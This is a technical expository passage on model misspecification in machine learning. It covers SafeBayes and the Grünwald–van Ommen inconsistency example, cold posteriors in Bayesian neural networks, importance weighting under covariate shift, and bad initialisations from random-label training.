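When the noise is equal everywhere, standard Bayesian averaging works very well, and adding 50 models with more irrelevant inputs makes almost no difference. When the data include the noiseless points, the posterior moves to larger and larger models as data arrive. Up to about 100 observations, its squared error, averaged over 30 runs, is around three times that of the best model. It is also overconfident, with predicted errors smaller than its actual errors. In a version that uses powers of a single input instead of separate inputs, the most probable model after 50 observations has about 50 terms.

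The posterior eventually recovers, but this takes many more observations with 101 models than with 51. Grünwald and van Ommen infer from their simulations that it might never recover with infinitely many models, but they don't prove this. They also acknowledge that they chose the data to cause trouble, and they leave open how often real data behave this way. Giving the easy points a little noise instead of none makes the problem milder but doesn't remove it. Cross-validation, which chooses a model by its accuracy on held-out data, also did badly, so the problem isn't limited to Bayesian methods.

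In the polynomial version, standard Bayesian averaging does very well once the noiseless half of the data is deleted, even though one would expect those points to be the most helpful because they lie exactly on the true function.

### A good log score with a large squared error

The explanation depends on how we score predictions. The *log loss* of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability density that it gave to the outcome. For a single linear model with noise variance σ² and expected squared error R, the expected log loss is

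R/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²).

For any fixed σ², a lower log loss means a lower squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen cite a theorem by Barron which guarantees that the total log loss of Bayesian predictions only slightly exceeds that of the best member of the class, even if every member is wrong. In this experiment, the difference after 100 observations is at most about 14, plus a constant. One would therefore expect the squared error to be close to the best as well.

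This doesn't follow, because the formula applies only to single members of the class. A Bayesian prediction averages many members and need not resemble any of them. In the polynomial version, half the data are at x = 0 and y = 0, so curves with many terms agree there and disagree elsewhere. The noise variance paired with these curves is very small, because they fit the data closely. The variance of the averaged prediction is this noise variance plus the variance between the curves, so it is small at x = 0 and larger elsewhere. The average therefore behaves like a model whose noise varies with x, which no single member of the class can represent.

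A made-up example shows how this can improve the log loss while making the predictions worse. Suppose the mixture's variance at x = 0 is a hundredth of the best model's. Elsewhere the two variances are equal, but the mixture's mean is wrong by 0.32.

| | Best single model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at x = 0 | 0.025 | 0.00025 |
| Variance elsewhere | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Error in the mean elsewhere | 0 | 0.32 |
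| Average squared error | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| Average log loss | −0.43 | −0.58 |

The mixture's log loss is ½ ln 100, or 2.3, lower than the best model's at each noiseless point and 2 higher on average at each noisy one. Since the two kinds of point are equally common, the mixture has the lower log loss overall, even though its squared error is three times as large. The individual curves in the mixture would score very badly on their own. Even with the right function, a model that assumed a variance of 0.00025 everywhere would have a log loss about 97 higher than the best model's at a typical noisy point.

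In the 2017 version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the failure to what they call *hypercompression*, in which a mixture beats the best single model by a wide margin. If the best model were true, the mixture's total log loss would be lower by K or more with probability at most e⁻ᴷ. In one run, the difference exceeded 30 after about 90 observations, which would have a probability of less than one in ten trillion. An analyst could therefore detect from the data that the model is wrong.

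Not all misspecification has this effect. *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (van Ommen, 2015) distinguishes benign misspecification from bad misspecification, in which the averaged prediction differs greatly from every member of the class. The bad kind can't occur if the class contains every mixture of its members. In regression, this would mean allowing the noise to be any mixture of normal distributions, which van Ommen considers impractical.

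Even when the posterior eventually settles on the best member of the model, misspecification can make it take longer. One of van Ommen's examples has two hypotheses, that a coin lands on heads 20% or 80% of the time. If the true figure is 60%, the posterior fails to favour 80% after 50 tosses in about one case in ten, which would almost never happen if the true figure were 80%.

### How SafeBayes chooses a weight for the data

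Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the data less weight. The *generalised posterior* is

π(θ | data, η) ∝ π(θ) · [p(data | θ)]^η,

where π(θ) is the prior and η is the *learning rate*. Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and setting η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. The usual shortcut for the coarsened posterior has the same form, but there the power depends on how much corruption the analyst expects. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, *SafeBayes*, chooses η from the data:

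1. Take a list of candidate values, such as 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8).
2. For each candidate and each observation, calculate the generalised posterior from the earlier observations only.
3. Calculate the log loss that each member of the class would have on the new observation, and average these losses over the posterior.
4. Add up the averages and choose the η with the lowest total.

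The important choice is the score used in step 3. The standard Bayesian score averages the probability densities and then takes the logarithm, so a mixture can score well by imitating something that none of its members can represent. If η is chosen by that score, it stays close to 1 and the predictions don't improve. SafeBayes averages the members' losses instead. Their average expected loss can't be lower than that of the best member, so a posterior scores well only if most of its probability is on members that predict well by themselves.

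With 100 points in the polynomial version, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4. A rough calculation suggests why a value near this works. Raising a normal likelihood to the power η has the same effect on the fitted coefficients as dividing the assumed noise variance by η. The best model has a noise variance of 1/40, but only the noisy points carry information about the function's slope, and their variance is 1/20. An η of 0.5 would correct for this by doubling the assumed variance.

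In the main experiment, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as in the well-specified version to reach the same squared error. This is about the best one could expect, since half the points carry almost no information. When the model was right, SafeBayes was only slightly worse than standard averaging.

Grünwald and van Ommen advise anyone who cares only about log loss to keep the ordinary posterior instead of using SafeBayes. The existing proof that SafeBayes converges requires a limit on how much the densities of any two members of the model can differ, which normal noise violates. Grünwald and van Ommen also confirm in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”* that SafeBayes cannot solve some problems caused by misspecification.

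### Cold posteriors

A neural network that classifies images also has a noise model, because the probabilities it gives to the labels express how uncertain each label is. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that Bayesian networks predicted better when the data counted for *more* than Bayes' rule allows. They used the distribution

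p_T(θ | data) ∝ exp(−U(θ)/T), with U(θ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) − log p(θ).

θ stands for the network's weights, p(θ) is their prior density, and T is the *temperature*. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and a *cold posterior* is one with T below 1. Lowering T to 0.1 raises both the likelihood and the prior to the tenth power, which is equivalent to including every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a normal prior by ten. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the weights with the lowest U, which ordinary training with a penalty on large weights tries to find.

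Wenzel and colleagues tested two networks. They trained the first, a 20-layer image classifier called ResNet-20, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The second classified film reviews from IMDB as favourable or unfavourable, and they trained it on 20,000 reviews and tested it on 25,000. Both networks had independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1 on their weights.

At T = 1, the Bayesian average classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained by ordinary gradient descent. Temperatures below 0.1 improved the average considerably, and even at T = 0.0001 it did better than the single network. On the reviews, accuracy was 82.0% at T = 1, and the best results came from temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Low temperatures also improved calibration on both tasks, meaning that the predicted probabilities were closer to how often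 the predictions were right.

If the prior and likelihood were right, no other temperature could perform better than T = 1 on average. The result suggests that the likelihood or the prior is wrong, or that the calculation didn't produce the true posterior.

### Errors of calculation and the choice of starting weights

No formula gives the posterior of a network this large, so Wenzel and colleagues sampled from it with a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that resembles gradient descent with added noise. The sampler gives each weight a momentum whose correct distribution is known, so one of their checks compared the sampled momenta with that distribution. The range that should contain 99% of the momentum statistics contained 98.9% of them for ResNet-20 and 95.4% for the text network.

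They also compared their sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the more accurate method that Gal and Smith used, on small networks with one to three layers of ten units. They generated the data from the prior and the model, so both were correct. The two methods agreed closely and predicted best at T = 1. The sampler is therefore unlikely to create the effect by itself, though its errors could matter more in large networks. Averaging over too few samples did not explain the effect either. They estimated that with infinitely many samples, the log loss of ResNet-20 at T = 1 would fall from about 0.36 to 0.34, still worse than at low temperatures.

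The advantage of ordinary training could also have come from good starting weights, which the noisy sampler might have lost. To test this, Wenzel and colleagues trained ResNet-20 by gradient descent, ran the sampler for 500 passes through the data, and then switched back to gradient descent. The network returned to its earlier accuracy, so the sampler had left it at weights that gradient descent could recover from. This is evidence against optimisation sensitivity as the explanation.

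Calculation errors are a better explanation for networks that use *variational inference*, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. This distribution often treats all the weights as independent. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that, when the exact posterior is normal, a suitably cooled approximation of this kind can match the exact posterior's predictions.

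A variant of Example B shows why. Suppose the two inputs nearly always agree, so the data determine w₁ + w₂ well but w₁ − w₂ poorly. Suppose also that each weight has a posterior variance of 1 and that their correlation is −0.9. For the input (1, 1), the exact variance of the prediction is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. The best independent approximation gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the variance of the prediction becomes 0.38, nearly twice the correct value. A temperature of about 0.53 brings it back to 0.2.

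The correction works only for inputs like those in the training data. For the input (1, −1), the exact variance is 3.8, which the approximation already understates by a factor of ten, and cooling reduces its estimate further. The correction explains why low temperatures can help an approximation of this kind, but not why they helped Wenzel and colleagues, who used a sampler.

### Clean labels and altered images

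Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, blame the model's assumptions about label noise. Labels in standard image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR are very reliable, so relabelling an image would add little information. Adlam and colleagues argue that common priors for Bayesian neural networks imply that labels are much less certain than they are.

For regression with normal noise and a normal prior on the function, lowering the temperature exactly corrects noise and prior variances that are too large by the same factor. The tempered posterior at temperature T is the ordinary posterior of a model in which both variances are multiplied by T. If the analyst has made both variances ten times too large, the cold posterior at T = 0.1 is the ordinary posterior of the model with the correct variances.

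Classification has no such exact equivalence. Suppose a network gives two labels the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. At T = 0.5, the likelihood uses their squares, 0.81 and 0.01, which don't add up to 1. Wenzel and colleagues reject a claim in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) that a simple change of likelihood always turns a cold posterior into an ordinary one.

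The squares have a meaning if the data set is curated. For example, two people might label each picture independently, with the picture entering the collection only if they agree. The probability that both choose the first label is 0.81, the probability that both choose the second is 0.01, and the missing 0.18 is the probability that they disagree. A model that ignored this selection would give each label too little weight. This could explain how a wrong likelihood produces the effect, but the explanation requires knowing how people assembled the data.

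*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) concludes instead that the effect is largely an artifact of *data augmentation*, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image, such as mirror images. Augmentation complicates the likelihood because the altered copies provide extra information, such as that a mirrored cat is still a cat, but are not independent observations. The usual method averages over the copies and counts each image once. Wenzel and colleagues mention earlier work that counted every image five times for this reason, which amounts to a temperature of 1/5.

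An experiment by Wenzel and colleagues partly supports this explanation. They trained ResNet-20 without augmentation and without batch normalisation, a technique that makes a network's output for one training image depend on the others processed with it. The best accuracy was 87.8%, at T = 0.019, compared with 87.1% at T = 1, and the log loss was almost the same at both temperatures. Removing the two techniques therefore eliminated most of the advantage of cooling.

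Wenzel and colleagues nevertheless doubt that these techniques are the whole explanation, because their text network used neither and still predicted best at a low temperature. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* disagrees more generally and finds that Bayesian networks can perform almost optimally at T = 1 and that cooling may hurt performance.

### Priors that favour poor functions

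Wenzel and colleagues think the prior is probably part of the cause. A normal prior on each weight implies a prior on the functions that the network computes. When they drew weights for ResNet-20 from this prior, each network assigned nearly all the CIFAR-10 images to just a few classes. This problem doesn't show in the average over many draws, where the classes are about equally likely.

Changing the variance of the prior didn't remove the effect. In simpler networks, the effect grew as Wenzel and colleagues added layers or made the layers wider. This fits the idea that a prior on weights has stronger unintended consequences in larger networks, but it doesn't show which prior would be better.

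They also varied the amount of training data, because a prior should matter most when data are scarce. As the number of training images fell, the log loss of ResNet-20 at T = 1 rose only gradually, while ordinary training did much worse. On the film reviews, the Bayesian average deteriorated quickly instead, and only this result points clearly to a harmful prior.

### Too much weight or too little

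SafeBayes and cold posteriors both use a power to repair a posterior, but SafeBayes lowers the weight of the likelihood, while a cold posterior raises it. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* cites SafeBayes in defence of tempering and calls the benefit of T < 1 "neither surprising nor discouraging" when a model is misspecified. But SafeBayes, as Grünwald and van Ommen describe it, searches only values of η up to 1, so it could not select a cold posterior.

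Misspecification can call for giving the likelihood either less weight or more. Suppose we want to estimate a mean from observations with normal noise of variance s², but the model assumes a variance of σ². Raising the likelihood to the power η changes the assumed variance to σ²/η, so the right choice is η = σ²/s². If the model assumes a variance of 1, η should be 0.5 when the true variance is 2, and 10 when it is 0.1. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, the points that determine the slope are noisier than the model assumes. According to Adlam and colleagues, image labels are less noisy than the model assumes.

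The ordinary posterior can also be said to *overfit* in the first case, following accidents in the training data too closely, and to *underfit* in the second, following the data too loosely. As 1/T increases, the average of U over the tempered posterior falls at a rate equal to the variance of U, so cooling always favours weights that do better on the training objective. Whenever cooling helps, then, the ordinary posterior must underfit, in the sense that it does not favour such weights strongly enough. This matches the ResNet-20 results, where the loose fit at T = 1 was an advantage with few images, when ordinary training overfitted, and a disadvantage with all 50,000.

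But underfitting doesn't show which assumption is wrong. A model would underfit if its likelihood assumed too much label noise or if its prior favoured poor functions, and cooling may reduce the error in both cases. Cooling also differs from SafeBayes with η above 1, because it raises the power of the prior as well as that of the likelihood.

### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

*Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) treats the effect as established in both regression and classification. It finds a suitable temperature by maximising a likelihood, which takes less computation than sampling again at every candidate value. Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments are a reason for caution, since choosing η by a likelihood failed there when squared error was the objective. This may be less of a problem when the objective is log loss.

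The effect also appears outside image and text classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) studies Bayesian Q-learning, in which a program learns from experience how much future reward to expect from each action and uses its uncertainty to guide exploration. The paper compares five temperatures on MinAtar, a set of simplified video games, and finds that lower temperatures are clearly associated with better performance. This is surprising because a cold posterior understates the uncertainty that the program needs to explore well. Carefully chosen image labels can't explain this result, but it might occur because the model overestimates the noise in the rewards.

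*Priors Matter* also cites a proof that, under certain conditions, tempering makes no difference to predictions once the sample is large. A program that learns by playing starts with very little data, so the proof doesn't rule out a benefit at that stage.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes the effect as a challenge to both the priors and the methods of calculation. It cites a 2022 paper which argues that the effect depends on the network's architecture and that data augmentation does not explain it in every model. Better priors are hard to design because a large network has far more weights than it needs, which obscures how a distribution over weights relates to the data.

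## Reweighting the training data when the inputs shift

SafeBayes and cold posteriors change the weight of all the training data at once. An analyst can also give some data points more weight than others, so that the training set resembles the data people will use the model on. This is the usual remedy for *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the rule from input to label stays the same. For example, a clinic that sees mostly early cancers might use a survival model trained at a hospital that treats mostly advanced ones.

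Write p_tr(x) and p_te(x) for the densities of the training and test inputs. The *importance weight* of an input is the ratio

w(x) = p_te(x)/p_tr(x).

Multiplying by this ratio turns an average over training inputs into an average over test inputs, so for any fixed function f and loss ℓ,

E_tr[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_te[ℓ(f(x), y)].

The weighted training error is therefore an unbiased estimate of the test error, provided the training inputs cover every region where test inputs fall.

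### When the weights change the best model

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that with a large sample, weighting by the density ratio is best if the model is misspecified, but equal weights are best if it is well-specified. With a moderate sample, the best weights lie between the two, and Shimodaira selects them with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

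Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, argues that when the model is well specified, the true parameter θ* remains the best choice however the inputs are reweighted. At any fixed x, the expected log loss of a parameter θ exceeds that of θ* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions for y, which is never negative. So θ* is the best choice at every x, and therefore on average over any distribution of inputs.

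A misspecified model usually has no member that is best everywhere, so the best compromise depends on where the inputs fall.

### Example A with new test inputs

Suppose the training inputs in Example A are still uniform on [−1, 1], but the test inputs are uniform on [0, 1]. The importance weight is 2 on the right half of the training interval and 0 on the left. The unweighted fit is the flat line 1/3. On [0, 1], the covariance of x and x² is 1/12, the same as the variance of x, so the weighted fit has a slope of 1. It passes through the point of averages, (1/2, 1/3), so it is the line x − 1/6.

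| Fit to y = x² | Error on [0, 1] | Error on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted line, 1/3 | 4/45 (0.089) | 4/45 (0.089) |
| Weighted line, x − 1/6 | 1/180 (0.0056) | 0.67 |
| Quadratic, weighted or unweighted | 0 | 0 |

Weighting cuts the line's test error to a sixteenth but makes the line much worse on the original inputs. The seed has no effect on either line.

Weighting does not help a quadratic model, and it makes the fit somewhat less precise if the labels are noisy. With noise of variance σ² and n training points, where n is large, the unweighted quadratic has an expected squared error on the test inputs of about 3σ²/n, not counting the noise itself. The weighted quadratic has an error of 6σ²/n, because the zero weights discard half the data. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of well-specified problems,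 no method improves on the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor.

Reweighting assumes that the rule from input to label is the same in the training and test data. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that if the data lack a relevant variable, both the estimated weights and the fitted model can be biased.

### Weighting as a test for misspecification

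An analyst can also use Shimodaira's result to test for misspecification, choosing weights only to see whether the fit changes. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, trace this idea to the econometrician Halbert White, who showed in 1981 that, under certain assumptions, weighted and unweighted least-squares fits of a well-specified model approach the same limit for any fixed set of weights. If the two fits differ by more than chance can explain, the model is misspecified. In Example A, reweighting changes the slope from 0 to 1.

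Agreement between the fits is weaker evidence, because the analyst may have chosen uninformative weights. The flat line y = 1/3 crosses the parabola at x = ±0.577, so weights that keep only the inputs very close to those points would leave the line almost unchanged. A test that compares only the fitted functions can also miss a wrong noise model. In Grünwald and van Ommen's coin-toss example, giving zero weight to the points at x = 0 leaves the fitted function at y = 0 but doubles the fitted noise variance from σ²/2 to σ².

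Wen and colleagues replace the analyst's choice of weights with a game. A learner picks a model, and then an adversary picks the weights, within limits, that maximise the model's loss. A *dominant strategy* is a model that does at least as well as every other model in the class, whichever weights the adversary picks. If one exists, reweighting is unnecessary for any shift within the adversary's limits. A well-specified class always has a dominant strategy, but a misspecified class can have one too. For example, a class with only one function has a dominant strategy, however bad that function is.

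Under mild conditions, if any dominant strategy exists, the unweighted fit is also one. Wen and colleagues therefore compare the worst-case loss of the unweighted fit with the lowest worst-case loss any model in the class achieves. If the two differ, no dominant strategy exists, and reweighting can help.

If they are the same, the test is inconclusive, as Example A shows. Suppose the adversary can only move inputs between the left and right halves of [−1, 1]. The flat line at 1/3 has an error of 4/45 on both halves, and no line has a lower worst-case error, so the test shows no difference. Yet the line x − 1/6 is far better if all the inputs are on the right. Wen and colleagues consider such cases contrived and never encountered one in their experiments. A stronger adversary, which can put all the inputs at a single point, exposes the problem. The flat line at 1/3 then has a worst-case error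 of 4/9, compared with 1/4 for a flat line at 1/2.

They fitted straight lines to noisy data generated from a straight line and from a cubic curve. The two worst-case losses were almost equal for the straight line but clearly different for the cubic, even against an adversary of moderate strength. On real data, linear models failed the test for liver disorders and car fuel consumption, and reweighting reduced the test loss in both cases. A more flexible model, based on a Gaussian kernel, removed the significant differences, so enlarging the hypothesis space was an alternative to reweighting. Where the linear model had passed, reweighting helped little and sometimes made predictions worse.

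The result depends on how much freedom the adversary has. Wen and colleagues remark that a strong enough adversary would make every real data set fail, because no model of real data is exactly right.

### Deep networks stop responding to the weights

*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that there is little systematic work on misspecified models with very many parameters. The best-known experiments on such models are in Byrd and Lipton's *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). They trained a convolutional network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to tell cats from dogs, weighting the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Weighting by class corrects for *label shift*, in which the proportions of the classes change, and not for covariate shift.

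Early in training, the importance weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most weight ratios. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their seed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 82% refers to majority votes over nine seeds, which vary less than single networks. But it gives no sign that the importance weights mattered more than the seed.

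The effect can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle. People usually train it on such a task for only three or four passes.

Stopping early therefore preserves the effect of reweighting. Batch normalisation and a penalty on large network weights each restore some of it, but dropout doesn't. Removing images of one class from the training set, instead of giving them less weight, also has a lasting effect on the predictions.

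### Why the effect fades

For linear classifiers, Byrd and Lipton draw on a result by Soudry and colleagues. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest training points. This boundary depends only on where the points are. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that giving a point a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, which doesn't move this boundary.

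A calculation with two points shows how slowly this happens. Put a positive example at x = 1 and a negative one at x = −1, and classify by the sign of sx + b. Let the loss on each example be e^(−z), where z is s + b for the positive example and s − b for the negative one. This is close to cross-entropy when z is large. Give the positive example a weight of 256 and start from s = b = 0. With very small steps, the boundary after training time t (the step size times the number of steps) is at

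x = −[ln(1 + 512t) − ln(1 + 2t)] / [ln(1 + 512t) + ln(1 + 2t)].

| Training time t | Position of the boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.70 |
| 1,000 | −0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.16 |
| Limit | 0 |

Both examples are on the correct side of the boundary throughout. The importance weight can raise b to only about 2.8, while s grows without limit, so the boundary −b/s drifts towards the middle. A penalty on large coefficients keeps s from growing, which preserves the shift. Byrd and Lipton give a similar explanation for why such a penalty works in networks but dropout doesn't.

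*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gave a theory of this fading for deep networks. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proved a related result for squared error that allows the importance weights to change during training. In a linear model with more coefficients than examples, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. If the training inputs are linearly independent, every weighting that drives the training error to zero leads to this fit. The paper extends the result to very wide neural networks. A penalty on the coefficients changes the outcome only if it is large enough to significantly worsen the fit to the training data.

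### What an unresponsive network reveals about its hypothesis space

A network that ignores importance weights might seem to be well-specified, given Shimodaira's result. Byrd and Lipton consider this explanation because their networks are very flexible and a picture of a cat or a dog has a definite label.

Importance weights matter only when a better fit at one point means a worse fit at another. A straight line can pass through any two points of the parabola in Example A. Weighting one of them 256 times as heavily as the other gives the same line, even though the model is badly misspecified. With a third point, the line can't fit them all and the weights start to matter. A network that fits every training example is like the line through two points. Its loss is already close to zero, so there is no trade-off for the weights to affect, whether or not the hypothesis space contains the right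 function for all the other inputs.

Byrd and Lipton's follow-up experiment supports this. They flipped 5% of the training labels, so about one in twenty dog pictures was labelled "cat". If cats are weighted more than 19 times as heavily as dogs, predicting "cat" for every picture gives the lowest expected loss. With enough data, a well-specified model would learn to do this. The networks still hardly responded to the weights, contrary to what correct specification predicts, and they were flexible enough to fit the flipped labels too.

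It doesn't show that a network will predict accurately after a shift either. In Example B, weighting the training points changes only the speed of training, so the error after the shift can still be large.

Wang and colleagues restored the effect of weighting by replacing cross-entropy, which falls exponentially as the margin z grows, with a loss that falls as an inverse power of z, such as 1/z. They proved that the final boundary of a linear classifier then depends on the weights. In the two-point example, the boundary would settle at about −0.73 instead of 0.

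They tested this on cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training set, and on photographs of faces where hair colour correlated with sex. They trained every network until it fitted all the training examples. Importance weights consistently improved test accuracy with the new loss but had little effect with cross-entropy. With the weights, the new loss was up to 9% more accurate than cross-entropy. Because the response to the weights depended on the loss even when the network and data stayed the same, that response can't reliably measure whether the hypothesis space contains the truth.

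### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) study when weighting helps in networks where only the last layer is retrained on new data. That layer often can't separate the classes. Weighting still works, but the best weights depend on the number of parameters relative to the amount of data.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of digit, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Without weighting, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but confused the rare ones with each other until step 183. With weighting, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, both methods end at the same solution, so the weights affect only the order of learning.

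Language models in pretraining are far from fitting all their data, so weights can have a larger effect. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens (pieces of text), with seven times as much general-knowledge text as mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss, without changing the data, raised the score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, from 27.67 to 38.59. The score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, also rose slightly, from 31.40 to 32.27.

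The rise in both scores points to optimisation, although in Shimodaira's setting a change like this would indicate misspecification. If training had reached the minimum of the weighted loss, giving mathematics more weight could not have reduced the loss on knowledge. This argument isn't conclusive, because test scores aren't training losses. Li and colleagues also explain the benefit through optimisation. In their theoretical model, a single set of coefficients fits both subjects perfectly, yet weighting still helps because it gives each subject its own step size during a limited number of noisy steps.

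*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) offers a view closer to misspecification, in which a model divides limited capacity between subjects and the effect of the data mixture depends on the model's size. If weighting helps mainly because capacity is limited, the benefit should shrink as models grow. Li and colleagues used one model size and ran most settings only once, so their results can't separate the two explanations or show how much the scores vary with the seed.

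## The same network started from a bad initialisation

Changing only the starting weights, while keeping the network, the data and the training objective the same, separates the two explanations more directly. If the trained network then generalises worse, the hypothesis space can't be the reason. In the best-known experiment of this kind, the bad starting weights come from a network that has memorised random labels.

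### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label and trained standard networks on them. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, fitted all 50,000 labels even though they were unrelated to the images. It classified 9.8% of the test images correctly, which is about chance for ten classes. With the true labels and the same settings, the network also fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was 85.8%. On ImageNet, a larger version fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

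Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different points in d dimensions. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a direction, which takes d weights, so that the points have different positions z₁ < z₂ < … < zₙ along it.
2. Add n hidden units. Unit j outputs max(z − bⱼ, 0), with thresholds b₁ < z₁ < b₂ < z₂ and so on. The first point then activates only the first unit, the second point activates the first two, and so on.
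3. Choose the output weight of the first unit to fit the first label, then that of the second unit to fit the second label, and continue to the last.

For CIFAR-10, this takes 103,072 weights, far fewer than Inception has. But the network's output depends on only a single number computed from each image, so there is little reason to expect it to classify new images correctly.

The random-label experiment therefore shows that the class is rich enough to fit the training set, but not that it is well-specified. As an extreme example, suppose every function in the hypothesis space stores labels for some finite list of images and outputs "cat" for everything else. This class can fit any labels on any training set, but it is badly misspecified.

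The experiment also doesn't show whether training will find a good function. Zhang and colleagues trained a plain network with one hidden layer, which fitted both the true and the random labels almost perfectly. Trained on the true labels, it reached a test accuracy of only 50.5%, about 35 percentage points below Inception's.

One classical explanation of good generalisation is that training effectively searches only a simple part of the class. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment counts against this. If the effective class were simple, training and test error would be close, so random labels would have produced high training error as well as high test error.

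### Random labels first, true labels second

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, used networks that had fitted random labels as starting points. SGD is stochastic gradient descent. Their procedure doesn't use the true labels until the last step:

1. Make several copies of each training image and black out a random share of the pixels in each copy.
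2. Give every copy its own random label.
3. Train the network on these copies, from ordinary starting weights, until it fits them.
4. Starting from the resulting weights, train on the original images with their true labels.

This starting point is worse than one obtained with ordinary random labels. Copies of the same picture usually have different labels, so the network can fit those labels only by responding to which pixels are missing. Final test accuracy fell as the number of copies increased.

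Liu and colleagues tested four image networks (VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, using five seeds for each setting. With plain SGD, nearly all the networks fitted the true training labels perfectly from both ordinary and bad initialisations, though DenseNet40 fell slightly short on some data sets. The bad initialisation reduced test accuracy by up to 40 percentage points, with the largest losses on CIFAR-100. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 84.8% from an ordinary initialisation and 56.0% from the bad one.

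The starting point causes this difference. Misspecification can't explain it, because both networks belong to the same class, and the search didn't stop too early, since both make no errors on the training set. Yet if we measure error by the share of wrong labels, Bottou and Bousquet's optimisation error is zero in both cases, so the whole difference counts as estimation error.

This case also differs from Example B, where all the solutions did equally well on new data of the same kind. Here the good network does better than the bad one on an ordinary test set.

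With plain SGD, the weights stayed close to the bad start. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the distance between the starting and final weights was about 0.2 times the size of the final weights, compared with 0.95 from an ordinary start. Liu and colleagues interpret this as SGD repairing the network just enough to fit the new labels. Similarly, training in Example B leaves part of the starting weights unchanged.

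### How far other training methods repair the damage

Liu and colleagues then added three common techniques to the second stage of training: data augmentation, *weight decay* (a penalty on large weights) and *momentum*, which carries part of each step over into the next. The results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training on the true labels | Test accuracy, ordinary start | Test accuracy, bad start |
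|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Each technique alone repaired most of the damage, and any two together repaired nearly all of it. Weight decay alone was the least reliable, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points across runs from the bad start.

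Liu and colleagues conclude that regularisation makes good models easier for a local search to find by penalising complicated models even when they fit badly, as well as helping to choose between models that fit equally well. The momentum result doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Momentum almost closed the gap by itself, but it changes only how the search moves, whereas augmentation and weight decay change the training objective. The momentum result is therefore the clearest evidence in the table that the problem lies in optimisation.

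Momentum may have helped simply by making the steps larger. Liu and colleagues set momentum to 0.9, which can make repeated steps in the same direction grow to ten times their usual length. They acknowledge that an unusually large learning rate, which also lengthens the steps, might let plain SGD escape from a bad start.

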